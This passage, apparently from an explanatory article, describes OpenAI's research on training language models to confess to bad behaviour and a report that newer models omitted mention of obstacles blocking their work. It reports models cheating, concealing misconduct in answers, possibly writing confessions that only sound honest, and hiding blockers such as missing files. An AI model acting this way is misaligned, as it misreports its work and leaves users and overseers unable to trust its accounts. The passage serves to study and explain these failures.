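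OpenAI researchers tried to remove that incentive in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After answering, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. A judge scores the report only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward and get a second one by admitting it. A version of GPT-5 trained this way often admitted bad behaviour that its main answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. The method doesn't stop the cheating, and it can't reveal mistakes the model doesn't recognise. It also relies on a judge to decide whether a confession is true, so a model might learn to write confessions that only sound honest.

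A model that cheats less is not necessarily more candid. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. But in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the name "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.
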